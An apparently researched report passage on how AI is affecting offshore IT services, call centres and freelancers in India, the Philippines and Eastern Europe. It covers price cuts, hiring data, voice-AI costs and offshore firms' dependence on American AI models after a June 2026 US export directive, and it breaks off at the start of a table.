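Records of actual use avoid some of these problems because they show what people do with AI, not what they might do. The ILO's ASEAN brief examines one week of conversations in February 2026 with Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic. Computer and mathematical work had the largest share, followed by education. Office and administrative support had a small share, although it includes many of the occupations with the highest exposure scores. The brief also cites Anthropic research by Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), which suggests that observed use remains below what is technically feasible.

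The records suggest that AI will reach programmers in Bengaluru or Kyiv before payroll clerks in Manila, but they probably understate clerical use. They come from conversations in Anthropic's chat application, and a company that automates its invoices or telephone lines would normally connect a model to its systems through an API or buy a finished product from another supplier, neither of which would appear in those conversations.

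Surveys of employers can detect such systems. Singapore's manpower ministry asked 2,560 private establishments about AI in early 2026, and 71.5 per cent had not begun to adopt it. Adoption was 74.1 per cent in information and communications but only 21.1 per cent in administrative and support services, the sector that includes call centres. A similar survey in the Philippines would cover only local employers, so it would miss a bank in Ohio that replaced its Manila call centre with AI, even if the call centre's operator took part.

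## Is AI already taking work from offshore providers?

AI has already lowered the price of offshore work, most visibly in Indian IT services. The evidence that it has reduced the number of offshore jobs is much weaker, and both the large Indian IT companies and the Philippine call centres were still adding staff in the latest figures. Prices, company accounts and hiring records are better evidence of AI's effect so far than scores of how exposed jobs are to AI, though each is incomplete.

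### Three ways a provider can lose work

A client can automate a task, for example by buying a system that answers customer calls. It can take the work in-house, because AI lets a few employees do what used to need a large team at a provider. Or it can keep the contract and insist on a lower price, because the provider now needs fewer people for the same job.

A provider can lose the whole contract when a client automates the work or brings it in-house, whereas with a price cut it loses part of the revenue but keeps the client.

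Most of the published evidence concerns price cuts. Listed companies discuss prices with investors every quarter, but clients that let contracts lapse seldom explain why. Industry executives do say they are losing some work entirely as customers use AI to move tasks in-house, according to Reuters' *AI Reshapes India's IT Services Sector Contracts* (2026). The published figures may therefore understate how often clients automate work themselves.

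A company that takes work in-house may still keep it offshore. If a bank drops an Indian provider and gives the work to its own capability centre in Hyderabad, the provider loses the business, but India keeps the export income and probably many of the jobs. India loses much more if the bank's programmers in New York use AI to do the work themselves.

### What clients now pay

The brokerage Nomura estimates that price cuts driven by AI will take 3 to 4 per cent off the revenue of Indian IT companies in the year to March 2027, according to webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026). Clients renewing a contract typically got a discount of 15 to 25 per cent before AI, and now get 25 to 40 per cent. The cuts have been deepest in writing and maintaining applications and in running clients' computer systems.

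These estimates fit together reasonably well. At their midpoints, the discount has grown by about 12.5 percentage points. If clients renew 28 per cent of the business in a year, the extra discount lowers revenue by 3.5 per cent. That renewal rate is consistent with contracts that last three to four years.

Nomura expects the drag to start easing within two to three quarters because a large part of the business has already been through one round of cuts. It also points to comments from Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys and Cognizant that price reductions are no longer speeding up. *AI may deepen pricing pressure on Indian IT services* (webindia123, 2026) reports that Systematix, another brokerage, found the pressure broadly stable in the September quarter but thinks it could intensify as models improve. Systematix has the better argument, since clients can ask for a further discount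 at each renewal if the technology has improved since the last one.

Cognizant reported in October that using AI to rebuild the transport management platform of Odyssey, a logistics company, produced a net saving of 37 per cent compared with the conventional method. Cognizant presumably chose a project that went well, but the figure is within Nomura's range.

Large companies face most of the pressure, according to a note by the brokerage Kotak in ANI's *IT Sector Growth Muted in Q2FY27* (2026). Kotak expected mid-sized companies to keep growing at a moderate to healthy rate. They have less old business to reprice and can bid low to win contracts from larger companies, so some of the revenue that TCS or Infosys loses probably stays in India.

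Profits have held up better than prices. TCS kept its operating margin at 24 per cent in the September quarter and Infosys at 21 per cent. *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) attributes this partly to AI-led productivity measures, and Kotak says the fall in the rupee also helped. If a company's prices fall and its margin doesn't, its costs must be falling too. Wages are the largest cost, so staff probably bear much of the adjustment through slower hiring and a cheaper mix of workers.

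### Revenue and headcount at the large Indian companies

Revenue is barely growing. ANI's *Indian IT Sector Growth Muted Amid AI Deflation, Geopolitics* (2026) puts the median growth of large Indian IT companies in the June quarter at about 0.35 per cent from the previous quarter, excluding currency effects. Growth was somewhat better in the September quarter. The figures below come from EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026) and *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%* (2026), IANS's *HCLTech adds 6,450 employees in Q2, highest quarterly hiring in 16 quarters* (2026), Business Standard's *BFSI demand, AI revenue help Indian IT firms weather Q2 growth slowdown* (2026), and Dhruvaraj's *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers* (2026), whose headline figure appears to be a misprint for 4,258.

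| July to September 2026 | TCS | Infosys | HCLTech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth on the previous quarter | 0.5% | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Staff on 30 September | 598,056 | 332,542 | 230,339 |
| Net change in staff over the quarter | +4,258 | +4,480 | +6,450 |
| Revenue that the company counts as AI work | $3.1bn a year, just over 10% | 10.5% | $219m ("advanced AI") |

The five largest companies, which also include Wipro and Tech Mahindra, added 16,055 people between April and September 2026 (Das, 2026, *India's Top IT Firms Add 16,055 Employees*), up from 3,097 in the same months of 2025. Only Wipro had a large drop in staff in the September quarter.

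Much of the apparent recovery is due to a weak 2025. TCS laid off nearly 20,000 people that year, which Das gives as the main reason for the low figure. If most of them left between April and September, the five companies would have added over 20,000 people without the layoffs, more than they did in 2026.

Staff growth also looks stronger in the September quarter because many Indian graduates start work then. HCLTech took on 6,136 graduates in the quarter, compared with 1,056 in the June quarter, when its total staff fell by 3,292. Comparing staff numbers with the previous September avoids this seasonal effect. Over that year, HCLTech's staff grew by 3,699, or 1.6 per cent, and Infosys's by 551, or less than 0.2 per cent.

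India's top IT companies added only 17 people in total in the nine months to December 2025, according to an Economic Times figure cited in *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026). The companies are now growing again, but Gaurav Vasu, who runs the research firm UnearthInsight, told Das that their likely total for the year would be the lowest in the past decade.

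New graduates accounted for 60 to 65 per cent of the net hiring. TCS took on about 10,000 graduates in the September quarter, but its total staff grew by only 4,258, so the number of other employees must have fallen by more than 5,000. A provider under price pressure has good reason to replace departing staff with beginners, who earn less. Programming teams at its clients seem to be shifting away from beginners.

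### Hiring at companies that adopted GitHub Copilot

The best evidence on AI and programming jobs comes from the companies that buy software work. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) followed 5,414 multinationals headquartered in the Americas and Europe from January 2021 to June 2025. These firms employ 45 million people, including 38 per cent of American programmers. Raymond and Dillon examined how hiring changed after a firm bought GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types and answers questions about it. Microsoft owns GitHub, and Dillon works at Microsoft Research.

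Raymond and Dillon used the dates of routine contract reviews because simply comparing firms that bought Copilot with firms that didn't would be misleading. The firms that bought it were larger and had already been hiring faster. All the firms already paid GitHub to store and manage their code, and met its sales staff on a fixed cycle, usually once a year, to review the contract. Adding a new product took much less effort during a review because the company's lawyers, security staff and purchasing staff were already dealing with GitHub.

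GitHub and its customers had set these dates before Copilot went on sale to companies in January 2023. A firm's hiring plans therefore had little to do with whether its first review came in February or November of that year. Larger firms tended to have earlier reviews, but controlling for size and industry barely changed the results.

A year after its review, a firm was about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs, and it was hiring 7.6 per cent fewer technical workers a month. Only some firms bought Copilot because of the review, so the effect on those firms must be larger than the average across all of them. Dividing the fall in hiring by the rise in adoption gives an estimate of that effect. In the quarterly data, 0.073 divided by 0.215 is 0.34 log points, or a 29 per cent fall in hiring. The estimate is rough, with a 95 per cent confidence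 interval from a 61 per cent fall to a 9 per cent rise.

The drop was concentrated among beginners in jobs that are mostly coding. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40 per cent, although the interval around that estimate also just reaches zero. Hiring of experienced engineers showed no clear change. Firms did not dismiss more people, and their total technical staff barely changed in the first year. Two checks suggest that Copilot was responsible. The same firms did not cut their hiring of accountants after a review, and reviews before Copilot existed had no effect on technical hiring.

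Raymond and Dillon then compared hiring in India with hiring in each firm's home country, using the 4,509 firms that had at least one employee in India in 2021 or 2022. Copilot could shift work in either direction. It might help engineers in India understand unfamiliar code and overcome language barriers, which would make them more attractive to hire. But the tasks firms send abroad may be the well-specified ones that AI does best, and firms may find it easier to cut hiring far from headquarters.

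| Technical hiring four quarters after the review | India | Home country |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated change, in log points | −0.060 | −0.029 |
| Standard error | 0.189 | 0.054 |
| Estimated change, as a percentage | −6% | −3% |
| 95% confidence interval, by calculation | −35% to +36% | −13% to +8% |

These estimates measure the effect of reaching a review, whether or not the firm then bought Copilot. The researchers say the estimates, if anything, suggest a larger slowdown in India, but the intervals are far too wide for a gap of three percentage points to be meaningful. In contrast, the chance that a firm hired any technical worker in India in a given quarter rose by 2.9 points, though this is also within the margin of error. The results don't rule out a large shift of hiring either to or away from India.

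The data also cover only part of offshore work. They count a multinational's own employees, so the Indian figures mostly describe capability centres. If a client stopped using Infosys because its own staff had Copilot, the change would not appear in the client's Indian headcount. The sample excludes companies based in Asia, so TCS and Infosys are not in it. Until mid-2025 Copilot mainly completed code and answered questions, whereas current AI agents can finish whole software tasks, so agents may well affect hiring more than Copilot did.

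### AI, interest rates and earlier over-hiring

Technical hiring at these multinationals began to fall in March 2022, ten months before they could buy Copilot. The US Federal Reserve was starting to raise interest rates quickly at the time, and the firms had hired unusually fast in 2021. Even at firms that never adopted Copilot, the monthly hiring rate fell from 2.7 per cent of staff in January 2022 to 1.8 per cent in December 2024.

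Quarterly hiring fell from 55.3 to 39.2 people per firm between 2022 and 2024. Raymond and Dillon estimate that Copilot caused 10 to 51 per cent of the fall, depending on how far their result applies beyond the firms that adopted Copilot because of a review. The low figure uses the most cautious assumption, and the high one assumes that every adopter reacted as strongly as those firms did. An intermediate assumption gives 19 per cent. The rest of the fall would come from causes such as interest rates, the end of the pandemic hiring boom, changes in American tax rules for software research, and other effects of AI.

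The same forces reached Indian providers through their mainly American clients. IANS's *India’s IT services sector growth to remain muted in 2 fiscals* (2026) describes a four-year slowdown, which began before AI could have had much effect on contracts. It attributes the slowdown to weak discretionary spending and geopolitical uncertainty as well as AI. Discretionary spending pays for projects that clients can postpone, such as a new customer app, and they usually cut it first when money is tight.

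The price cuts of 2025 and 2026 are easier to attribute to AI, because clients are asking for a share of the savings from the hours it cuts. Sales at India's ten largest listed IT companies grew 3.6 per cent in the year to March 2026, which is about as much as Nomura's estimated drag of 3 to 4 per cent. If growth is similar this year, AI may be roughly halving it. Even without AI, high energy prices and a weak economy would keep growth below the rates of the 2010s.

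### The Philippines and its neighbours

The main Philippine figures show growth. Contact centres earned $33.9 billion in 2025 and hired more than 60,000 agents, according to The Manila Times' *AI and the entry-level squeeze in BPO* (2026). The hiring figure is probably a net gain, because contact centres lose so many people each year that total recruitment must be much higher. Just over half of the companies described their adoption of AI as moderate.

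The wider IT-BPM industry also kept hiring. Its workforce grew by about 12 per cent between 2023 and 2025, and its revenue by about 13 per cent. If AI had let each agent handle many more calls at the old price per call, revenue would have grown much faster than employment. It didn't, so either AI's effect on productivity was still small or providers had passed the gain on to clients through lower prices. Totals for 2026 will be more informative, because AI voice systems have improved a great deal.

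Official statistics may miss some of the losses. According to a worker whom a Manila Times columnist calls Jose, his employer, a large outsourcing company, began automating its performance reports around 2022. The company froze outside hiring and by 2025 had cut half of his department, recording the cuts as redundancies without mentioning automation. This is one person's account, but employers have little reason to write "AI" on a redundancy form, and nobody has published the industry's employment by age. The industry association IBPAP is reviewing its projections because the technology has changed faster than it expected.

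The ILO looked for effects of AI on employment in its July 2026 brief on Southeast Asia. Jobs in the four exposed gradients rose from 66 million in 2017 to 74 million in 2022 and 80 million in 2025. That is growth of about 2.3 per cent a year before 2022 and 2.6 per cent after, with no sign of a regional decline. But growth slowed in gradient 4, the most exposed group, and rose slightly in gradient 3.

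The Philippines did less well than the region. The share of its workers in gradient 4 fell noticeably during 2023, and the share of young workers in those jobs fell markedly. Thailand had a similar fall among the young, but Viet Nam did not. Philippine youth unemployment was 6.9 per cent in both 2022 and 2023, so young people who missed out on these jobs seem to have found others or stayed in education.

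The ILO doesn't claim that AI caused any of this, and AI is unlikely to be the main cause because few employers had built it into their operations by 2023. The Philippine series ends in 2024. Gradient 4 excludes contact-centre clerks, so the ILO's warning about young Filipinos applies more to typists and payroll clerks than to call-centre agents.

### Freelancers feel it first

AI affects freelance platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr sooner than outsourcing companies, because clients hire for one small job at a time and do not have to wait for a contract to end. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (Hasan, 2026) summarises the research. Demirci and colleagues (2025) found that, within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts on one leading platform for writing and coding jobs that AI could easily do fell by 21 per cent relative to posts for manual work. Posts for image creation fell by 17 per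 cent after image generators arrived. Hui and colleagues (2024) found that freelancers in the most affected occupations lost jobs and income.

Hasan interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in mid-2025. Twenty-one used generative AI in their work, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 were in both groups. Most of those who saw replacement thought it would affect others, such as beginners or people in another trade, and used AI to stay safe themselves.

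They also described how prices fall. One designer said his community of freelancers used to refuse to design a logo for less than five dollars, and that people now do it for one to three. He blamed inexperienced competitors first, then template websites and AI. Another said that when she asked a client why they were offering less, the client replied, "I can do this with AI, too." The client could get a lower price without using AI, or even being right about what it could do. A web developer said that clients now build 60 to 70 per cent of a project with AI, get stuck, and pay a fairly senior person to finish.

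Hasan calls the pattern an "adoption bind". Each worker gains from using AI, but when competitors and clients use it too, the time saved becomes a reason for clients to pay less. The evidence is thin. Hasan interviewed mostly students, whom he found through personal contacts and Facebook groups. Only three described price pressure directly, and none said that their own use of AI had lowered their prices. But the large Indian companies describe much the same bargaining, conducted through lawyers and longer contracts.

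### Uruguay, Poland, Romania and Ukraine

Ukraine's computer services exports fell from about $7.3 billion in 2022 to roughly $6.5 billion in 2024, according to its national bank. Little of that decline should be attributed to AI, because the army has called up programmers, power cuts have interrupted work, and some clients have moved projects to safer countries.

The Indian evidence is at best a rough guide to the other three countries. Poland's service centres most resemble the capability centres in Raymond and Dillon's study, where the result for India was inconclusive. Romania and Uruguay have many smaller software companies, which face the same demands for discounts as Indian providers. If Kotak is right about mid-sized companies, though, they may also be winning work from larger rivals. These companies' programmers cost more than Indian ones, so a client can save more by using AI.

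### Will cheaper work create more demand?

The main argument that offshore work will last is that clients will buy more of it when it costs less. The brokerage CLSA thinks this extra work could outweigh the fall in prices by the year ending March 2030, according to webindia123's *AI volumes may outweigh revenue deflation for IT sector by FY30* (2026).

If the price of a piece of work falls by 30 per cent, clients must buy 43 per cent more of it for revenue to stay the same. With Nomura's range of 25 to 40 per cent, they must buy 33 to 67 per cent more. Likewise, if a project needs 30 per cent fewer hours, the provider needs 43 per cent more projects to keep everyone busy.

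Most of the large Indian companies are still growing, so new work has so far slightly more than made up for the price cuts. This supports the argument that lower prices bring in more work, though many contracts had not yet come up for renewal in this period. Evidence on jobs is less encouraging. Raymond and Dillon's estimates include any extra software that firms built because Copilot made it cheaper, and the firms still hired fewer technical workers in the first year. Demand may take longer than a year to respond, since companies need time to think of new projects and fund them.

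### Will integration work replace what AI takes away?

Nomura considers the threat to IT services companies overstated because large companies run thousands of old systems, and somebody has to connect AI to them, clean up the data and check the results. It expects AI-related business to grow from about 10 per cent of the sector's revenue to between 15 and 20 per cent by March 2028.

Whether that is enough depends on the rest of the business. Suppose a company earns 10 from AI work and 90 from traditional work, and the traditional part shrinks by 5 per cent to 85.5. If AI work then makes up 15 per cent of the total, the bottom of Nomura's range, the company earns 100.6 and has hardly grown. At 20 per cent, the top of the range, it earns 106.9, which is modest growth.

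The AI revenue figures are also hard to interpret. Companies define the category differently, as EconoTimes points out, and some of the revenue may come from work they would have done anyway under another name. Most AI projects are short, so companies have to keep finding new ones. But these projects earn better margins than big traditional contracts, where competition has pushed prices to a barely manageable level, according to Venu Lambu, chief executive of the Indian IT company LTM.

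Rohit Tandon, who leads Deloitte's AI practice in the United States, doubts that the big Indian companies will get this work in their present form. In Business Standard's *India's IT giants face identity crisis as AI disrupts traditional biz model* (2026), he argues that they have competed mainly on cost and that new companies without that history are more likely to lead. Deloitte also sells AI consulting, so he has an interest in this view. He also thinks new Indian companies could take the opportunity, which would be bad for TCS but not necessarily for India.

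### Will AI become more expensive than people?

In January 2026 the American research firm Gartner forecast that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 for each customer-service case it resolves. That would exceed the cost of many offshore agents. According to Ravindran and colleagues, Gartner expects this because data centres are becoming more expensive and because AI companies, which now sell below cost to win customers, will eventually have to make a profit.

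Today's prices are far from that. Ravindran and colleagues collected prices from industry guides, several of them written by companies that sell voice AI.

| India, 2026 | Rupees per minute | Six-minute call, at 85 rupees to the dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Human agent, all costs included | 8–20 | $0.56–1.41 |
| Managed voice AI service | 4–9 | $0.28–0.64 |
| Cheapest voice AI, without set-up or support | 0.4–2 | $0.03–0.14 |

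One estimate is that a human agent costs four to five times as much as a managed AI service, but the cost ranges behind it suggest a little over twice as much. The gap is even smaller per resolved case, because AI fails on some calls. If it resolves only half of them, its cost per resolution doubles to between $0.56 and $1.28, about the same as a human agent's cost per call. The client then also pays a person to handle the other half.

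To reach $3, a six-minute call would have to cost roughly five to eleven times as much as it does now if AI resolved every call, and more than twice as much if it resolved half. Rising data-centre costs could push the price up, but Systematix expects the cost of processing text with AI to keep falling, and call centres can use modest models for simple questions. Longer and harder calls could reach $3 much sooner, because they use more AI processing and AI fails on them more often.

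Gartner's other forecasts are hard to reconcile with this one. In 2022 it predicted that conversational AI would cut the cost of contact-centre agents by $80 billion in 2026, and in 2025 that AI would resolve 80 per cent of common customer-service problems without a person by 2029, cutting operating costs by about 30 per cent. The predictions could all come true if AI first got cheaper and later became more expensive. In that case many offshore call centres would have lost their contracts before the price rise could help them.

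Some companies have gone back to human workers because of concerns about quality. The best-known example is Klarna, a Swedish payments company, which announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer-service agents. In 2025 it began hiring people again, and its chief executive admitted that the focus on cost had lowered quality. Ravindran and colleagues treat such reversals as one of seven ways AI changes jobs, but don't estimate how common they are.

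A reversal doesn't necessarily help the provider that lost the work. The client may hire at home, choose another country, or bring back only a small team for the calls that AI handles badly. According to Ravindran and colleagues, in India these include calls in which the customer has several problems at once and switches between languages while explaining them.

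## How much do offshore providers rely on foreign AI models?

The large Indian IT companies have protected their margins partly by using AI to do the same work in fewer hours, so some of their profit already depends on models that American companies own and run. Providers don't publish how much of their work would stop without those models, so any estimate has to draw on the tasks that use AI, the accounts used for those tasks, and published partnerships and usage figures.

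### What stops when the model goes

Programmers mostly use these models through coding assistants, which now include agents that submit finished changes, called pull requests, for a colleague to approve. According to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), GitHub recorded 83,000 pull requests associated with AI agents in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026.

If a provider loses access to its AI assistant, it still has the code and the tests, and most of the work can continue by hand. Anthropic sampled a million conversations with Claude from one week in November 2025 and had the model estimate whether each user could have done the task alone. For software requests, it estimated that 82 per cent of users could have. The rest needed something beyond their own skills, such as code in a language they didn't know. By the same measure, Indian users could have done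 84.6 per cent of all their tasks alone, compared with 87.9 per cent for users worldwide.

Claude also estimated that a typical software request took 16 minutes with its help and would have taken 3.3 hours without. Programmers who lost access to it would slow down by less than this twelvefold difference, because people give a model the jobs it does well, and Claude judged that it had succeeded in only 61 per cent of these requests. Still, a team that had quoted a client a price based on AI speeds would miss its deadlines.

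Coding also uses stronger models than office work does. Anthropic (2026) found that Opus, then among its most capable models, handled 54 per cent of sessions in its coding agent, Claude Code, but only 10 per cent in its chat application and its office agent, Cowork. A government that restricted only the strongest models would therefore disrupt programming teams in Bengaluru more than payroll offices in Manila.

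In call centres, models mainly suggest replies to the agent. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in a large call centre, where such a tool raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15 per cent, with larger gains for less experienced agents. Losing the tool would cut each agent's output by about 13 per cent. Beginners who had never worked without it would probably struggle most, but they could still take calls. If an automated voice line fails, however, all its callers join the queue for human agents, and the provider may have kept only enough agents for the difficult calls.

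Back offices use models to read invoices, claims and emails and to enter the contents into a client's records. In Anthropic's sample of API traffic from the same week, building and maintaining invoice systems made up 0.24 per cent of requests and sorting emails 0.23 per cent. These shares are small, but businesses of every kind use the service. If a back office lost access to the models, clerks could enter invoices by hand, and an invoice can wait a day, unlike a phone call. But an office that had gone from fifty clerks to ten, who check only the doubtful cases, would have too few people to enter them all.

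Providers also build client products that depend on a model, and these may have no manual version. An insurer's claims system might read each claim, compare it with the policy and propose a payment. Without the model, the insurer would need trained claims handlers, whom the provider may never have employed.

### Whose account is it?

A loss of access reaches offshore staff differently depending on who holds the contract with the model provider.

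| Who holds the account | Example | If the model provider closes the account | If a government bars foreign users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client | A programmer in Pune logs in to an American bank's coding assistant | The bank's staff and its contractors all lose the tool | The bank's American staff keep the tool and the programmer in Pune loses it |
| The offshore provider | An IT company buys licences for its own engineers | The provider's teams lose the tool on every project that uses it | The same, except for any staff who still qualify |
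| A software company | A call centre uses a help-desk program with a model inside it | The software company has to find another model, and the call centre waits | The outcome depends on how the software company checks its users |

A ban on foreign users does the most damage to offshore staff when the client holds the account for the AI model. The client's American employees can still use the model, so the client has a strong reason to move the work to them. Offshore staff then lose the work as well as access to the model, and the provider may not get the work back when the ban ends.

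The US directive of June 2026 was a ban of this type. It covered everyone who was not a US citizen, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to Business Today, an Indian business magazine. Anthropic had no practical way to apply the ban only to non-citizens, so it withdrew the two models from everyone, including American clients. If model providers learn to check each user's nationality or location, the next directive could cut off offshore workers while their clients keep access.

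Global capability centres probably belong in the table's client row, because a multinational normally buys software for the whole group. That would put most of their staff in India on a foreign parent's account. An analyst told Business Today that such controls might stop companies from running the same model at all their locations and make them more cautious about investing in it. Pareekh Jain, who runs an Indian consultancy, told the magazine that a lack of access could harm India's reputation as a place for AI work, for both capability centres and IT providers.

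Models built into other companies' products are the hardest to trace. A call centre may buy transcription, reply suggestions and quality checks from three software companies without knowing that all three use the same model. This is a concentration risk, meaning that many services could fail together because they depend on one supplier. A provider cannot find this risk by reading its own list of suppliers.

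### Partnerships with model providers

TCS announced the largest of the recent agreements on 11 June 2026, a day before the US directive. The company will give Claude to 50,000 employees across 56 countries, in engineering, finance, legal, marketing and sales (Anthropic, 2026). That is about 8 per cent of its staff. Employees use Claude under an enterprise-wide licence (TCS, 2026), so TCS holds the account.

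Under the agreement, TCS also plans to sell and run Claude-based systems for clients, including systems for insurance claims and for lending advice at banks. Its British life insurance and pensions business, Diligenta, will use Claude to serve more than 22 million policyholders. N Chandrasekaran, the chairman of TCS's parent company, has predicted that TCS will have as many AI agents as human employees within three years, according to Outlook Business. At its present size, that would mean about 600,000 agents, which TCS could not replace with people at short notice.

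Infosys reached a similar agreement with Anthropic in February and is building Claude and Claude Code into Topaz, its collection of AI services and platforms (Anthropic, 2026). According to Infosys, the work starts with a dedicated centre for telecommunications companies and will extend to finance, manufacturing and software development. Infosys also reached an agreement that month with OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT.

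HCLTech signed with OpenAI in June 2025. It has put OpenAI's models into its main AI platforms and made ChatGPT available to its workforce of about 223,000, according to *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Shutdown* (2026), an article from the Indian brokerage HDFC SKY. Wipro and Tech Mahindra get OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, so their access depends on Microsoft as well as OpenAI.

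Most of the large companies work with more than one model provider, which Business Today considers a hedge. This protects them if one provider fails or raises its prices, but much less if the US government restricts access, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are all American. Their ties to non-American developers are small so far. TCS also works with Mistral AI, a French company, and HCLTech is paying $150 million for about a tenth of Sarvam AI, an Indian model developer.

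Analysts told Business Today in June that the directive was unlikely to disrupt current projects because most partnerships were at an early stage. An August report by the bank UBS, covered in IANS's *Indian IT firms emerge as key partners for global AI labs* (2026), supports this. Infosys managers said clients' main obstacle was the state of their data, not access to models. UBS also found that the model providers need the IT companies. OpenAI could not keep up with businesses' demand for help adopting Codex, its coding assistant, so it turned to Infosys, TCS, Accenture, Capgemini and Cognizant. This need gives the Indian companies some commercial influence over their suppliers, but they have no influence over an American export rule.

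The big call-centre companies in Manila have much less visible ties to foreign AI providers. Many are foreign-owned, and the parent company may choose the software for sites in several countries. Teleperformance, a French group with a large Philippine workforce, announced in 2023 that it would build generative AI tools on Microsoft's Azure. Philippine companies more often report how far they have adopted AI than whose model they use.

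Other Philippine figures measure AI's potential. Public First (2026) estimates that AI tools for customer support and office workflows could add 180 billion pesos (about $3 billion) a year to the value of the BPO sector. In February the research company Capital Economics ranked the Philippines 43rd of 47 countries on its ability to benefit from AI, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines ranks near bottom globally in AI readiness* (2026). The low rank doesn't protect call centres from losing access to foreign models, because a site in Cebu can use its American parent's systems even if the country is poorly prepared.

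Poland's foreign-owned service centres probably use AI models through their parent companies' accounts, as Indian capability centres do. The smaller software companies of Romania, Ukraine and Uruguay are likely to buy standard subscriptions or use their clients' accounts, and they do not announce either arrangement publicly.

### What AI revenue measures

Infosys earned about 5.5 per cent of its quarterly revenue from AI services, according to an HDFC SKY article published in June. By the September quarter, the share had nearly doubled to 10.5 per cent, close to TCS's share. New contracts, a wider definition of AI services, or both may explain the rise.

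These shares are a poor measure of dependence because they overstate it in some ways and understate it in others. AI revenue includes jobs such as cleaning up a client's data, which could continue without any particular model. It normally leaves out ordinary projects on which engineers use AI. Suppose a company earns $10 million from AI projects and $90 million from maintaining old software, and half of the maintenance engineers use a coding assistant. The company would report an AI share of 10 per cent, but losing the assistant would slow another $45 million of work. This unreported dependence will grow as assistants spread, even if the company never sells another AI project.

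### Usage by country

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product, with comparable figures for all six countries. Microsoft bases the estimates on anonymised data on the use of its own software, adjusted for each country's mix of devices, internet access and population.

| Share of working-age people using generative AI | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 |
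|---|---|---|
| Poland | 26.4% | 28.5% |
| Uruguay | 20.9% | 22.5% |
| Philippines | 17.1% | 18.3% |
| Romania | 15.3% | 16.2% |
| India | 14.2% | 15.7% |
| Ukraine | 9.1% | 9.0% |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% |

In the first quarter of 2026, the world figure rose to 17.8 per cent and Poland's rose to 31.0 per cent, just below the US figure of 31.3 per cent.

The ranking has little to do with offshore work. Ukraine comes last even though it exports billions of dollars' worth of programming, and Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* links the country's low rate to the war. As with exposure, the offshore industry is too small to change a national rate much, since it employs about 0.6 per cent of working-age people in India and about 2.5 per cent in the Philippines.

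Murugan and colleagues found that the AI exposure of a country's jobs predicts its AI adoption rate in Microsoft's data. That exposure depends mostly on the share of workers who do office work, which is 14 per cent in India and 61 per cent in the United States.

Microsoft's measure also excludes AI features inside other software, such as enterprise systems, and covers only selected AI websites and apps, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026). These embedded features are the kind of AI use that matters most to a call centre. An agent whose help-desk program drafts replies with AI does not count as a user unless the agent also uses a chatbot.

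Anthropic's usage index divides a country's share of Claude conversations by its share of the working-age population, as the company's *Geography* explains, so a score of 1 means that a country uses Claude in proportion to its working-age population. In November 2025 Poland scored 1.41 and India 0.22, according to figures reposted in Rozumny's *Claude AI Usage by Country*. By February 2026 India had reached 0.28 and ranked 98th of 116 countries, according to Business Today's *India ranks low on Claude usage, but leads in coding* (2026). Poland ranks 37th, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Tak świat używa sztucznej inteligencji. Najnowszy raport Anthropic przynosi kilka niespodzianek* (2026). Anthropic releases most country scores as data files with little commentary, so the other four countries are harder to compare.

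On this index, Poland uses Claude more than six times as heavily as India, but in Microsoft's data its rate of generative AI use is less than twice India's. Microsoft counts anyone who used a generative AI product at all, whereas Anthropic counts conversations with Claude, so a few heavy users can raise a small country's score.

India scores low on use per head, but its use appears to be concentrated in its IT industry. Anthropic's brief on India ranks the country second in total use, with 5.8 per cent of all conversations. Software made up 45.2 per cent of the tasks that Anthropic could classify, the highest share of any country. Maharashtra, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka and Delhi, which contain most of the big technology centres, accounted for more than half of Indian use.

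Even these records leave out the licences that TCS and Infosys buy, because they cover only Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans, which mostly serve individuals. Yet 51.3 per cent of Indian conversations on those plans were for work, so some programmers evidently rely on their own accounts. Employers may not know about these accounts, and a provider that counted only its official licences would underestimate how much access its teams could lose.

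### Local processing keeps the data but not the control

In November 2026 OpenAI began processing requests inside India, so a request from an office in Chennai no longer has to go to a data centre abroad. This helps a bank or hospital comply with rules on sending personal records overseas and makes the service less vulnerable to a damaged undersea cable.

OpenAI still owns the model, issues the keys and decides which accounts work. As an American company, it must obey US government orders wherever its servers are. The June directive applied to people by citizenship, so it covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in California. A similar order to OpenAI would bar an Indian programmer from using a model hosted in their own city.

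Local processing in India also benefits exporters less than it benefits companies that serve Indian customers. Offshore staff mostly handle foreign clients' records, and a German insurer is more likely to want its data kept in Europe than processed in Chennai. An Indian bank benefits more because its customers and regulator are in India.

Open-weight models avoid the problem of control, but in India they mostly run on chips from the American company Nvidia. Jain expects any new restrictions to affect future chips, software updates and technical support more than installed equipment, so these systems would probably keep running but fall behind over time.

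## Who can cut off access to a foreign model, and what happened in June 2026?

The model provider, the provider's government or an offshore firm's own government can cut off the firm's access to a foreign AI model. The firm can also lose access if the service breaks down. Warning ranges from several months to none. In June 2026 the US government gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, and Anthropic's customers got no notice.

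### Seven ways to lose a model

| Cause | Who decides | Example | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control | Usually the provider's government | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | About 90 minutes for Anthropic, none for customers |
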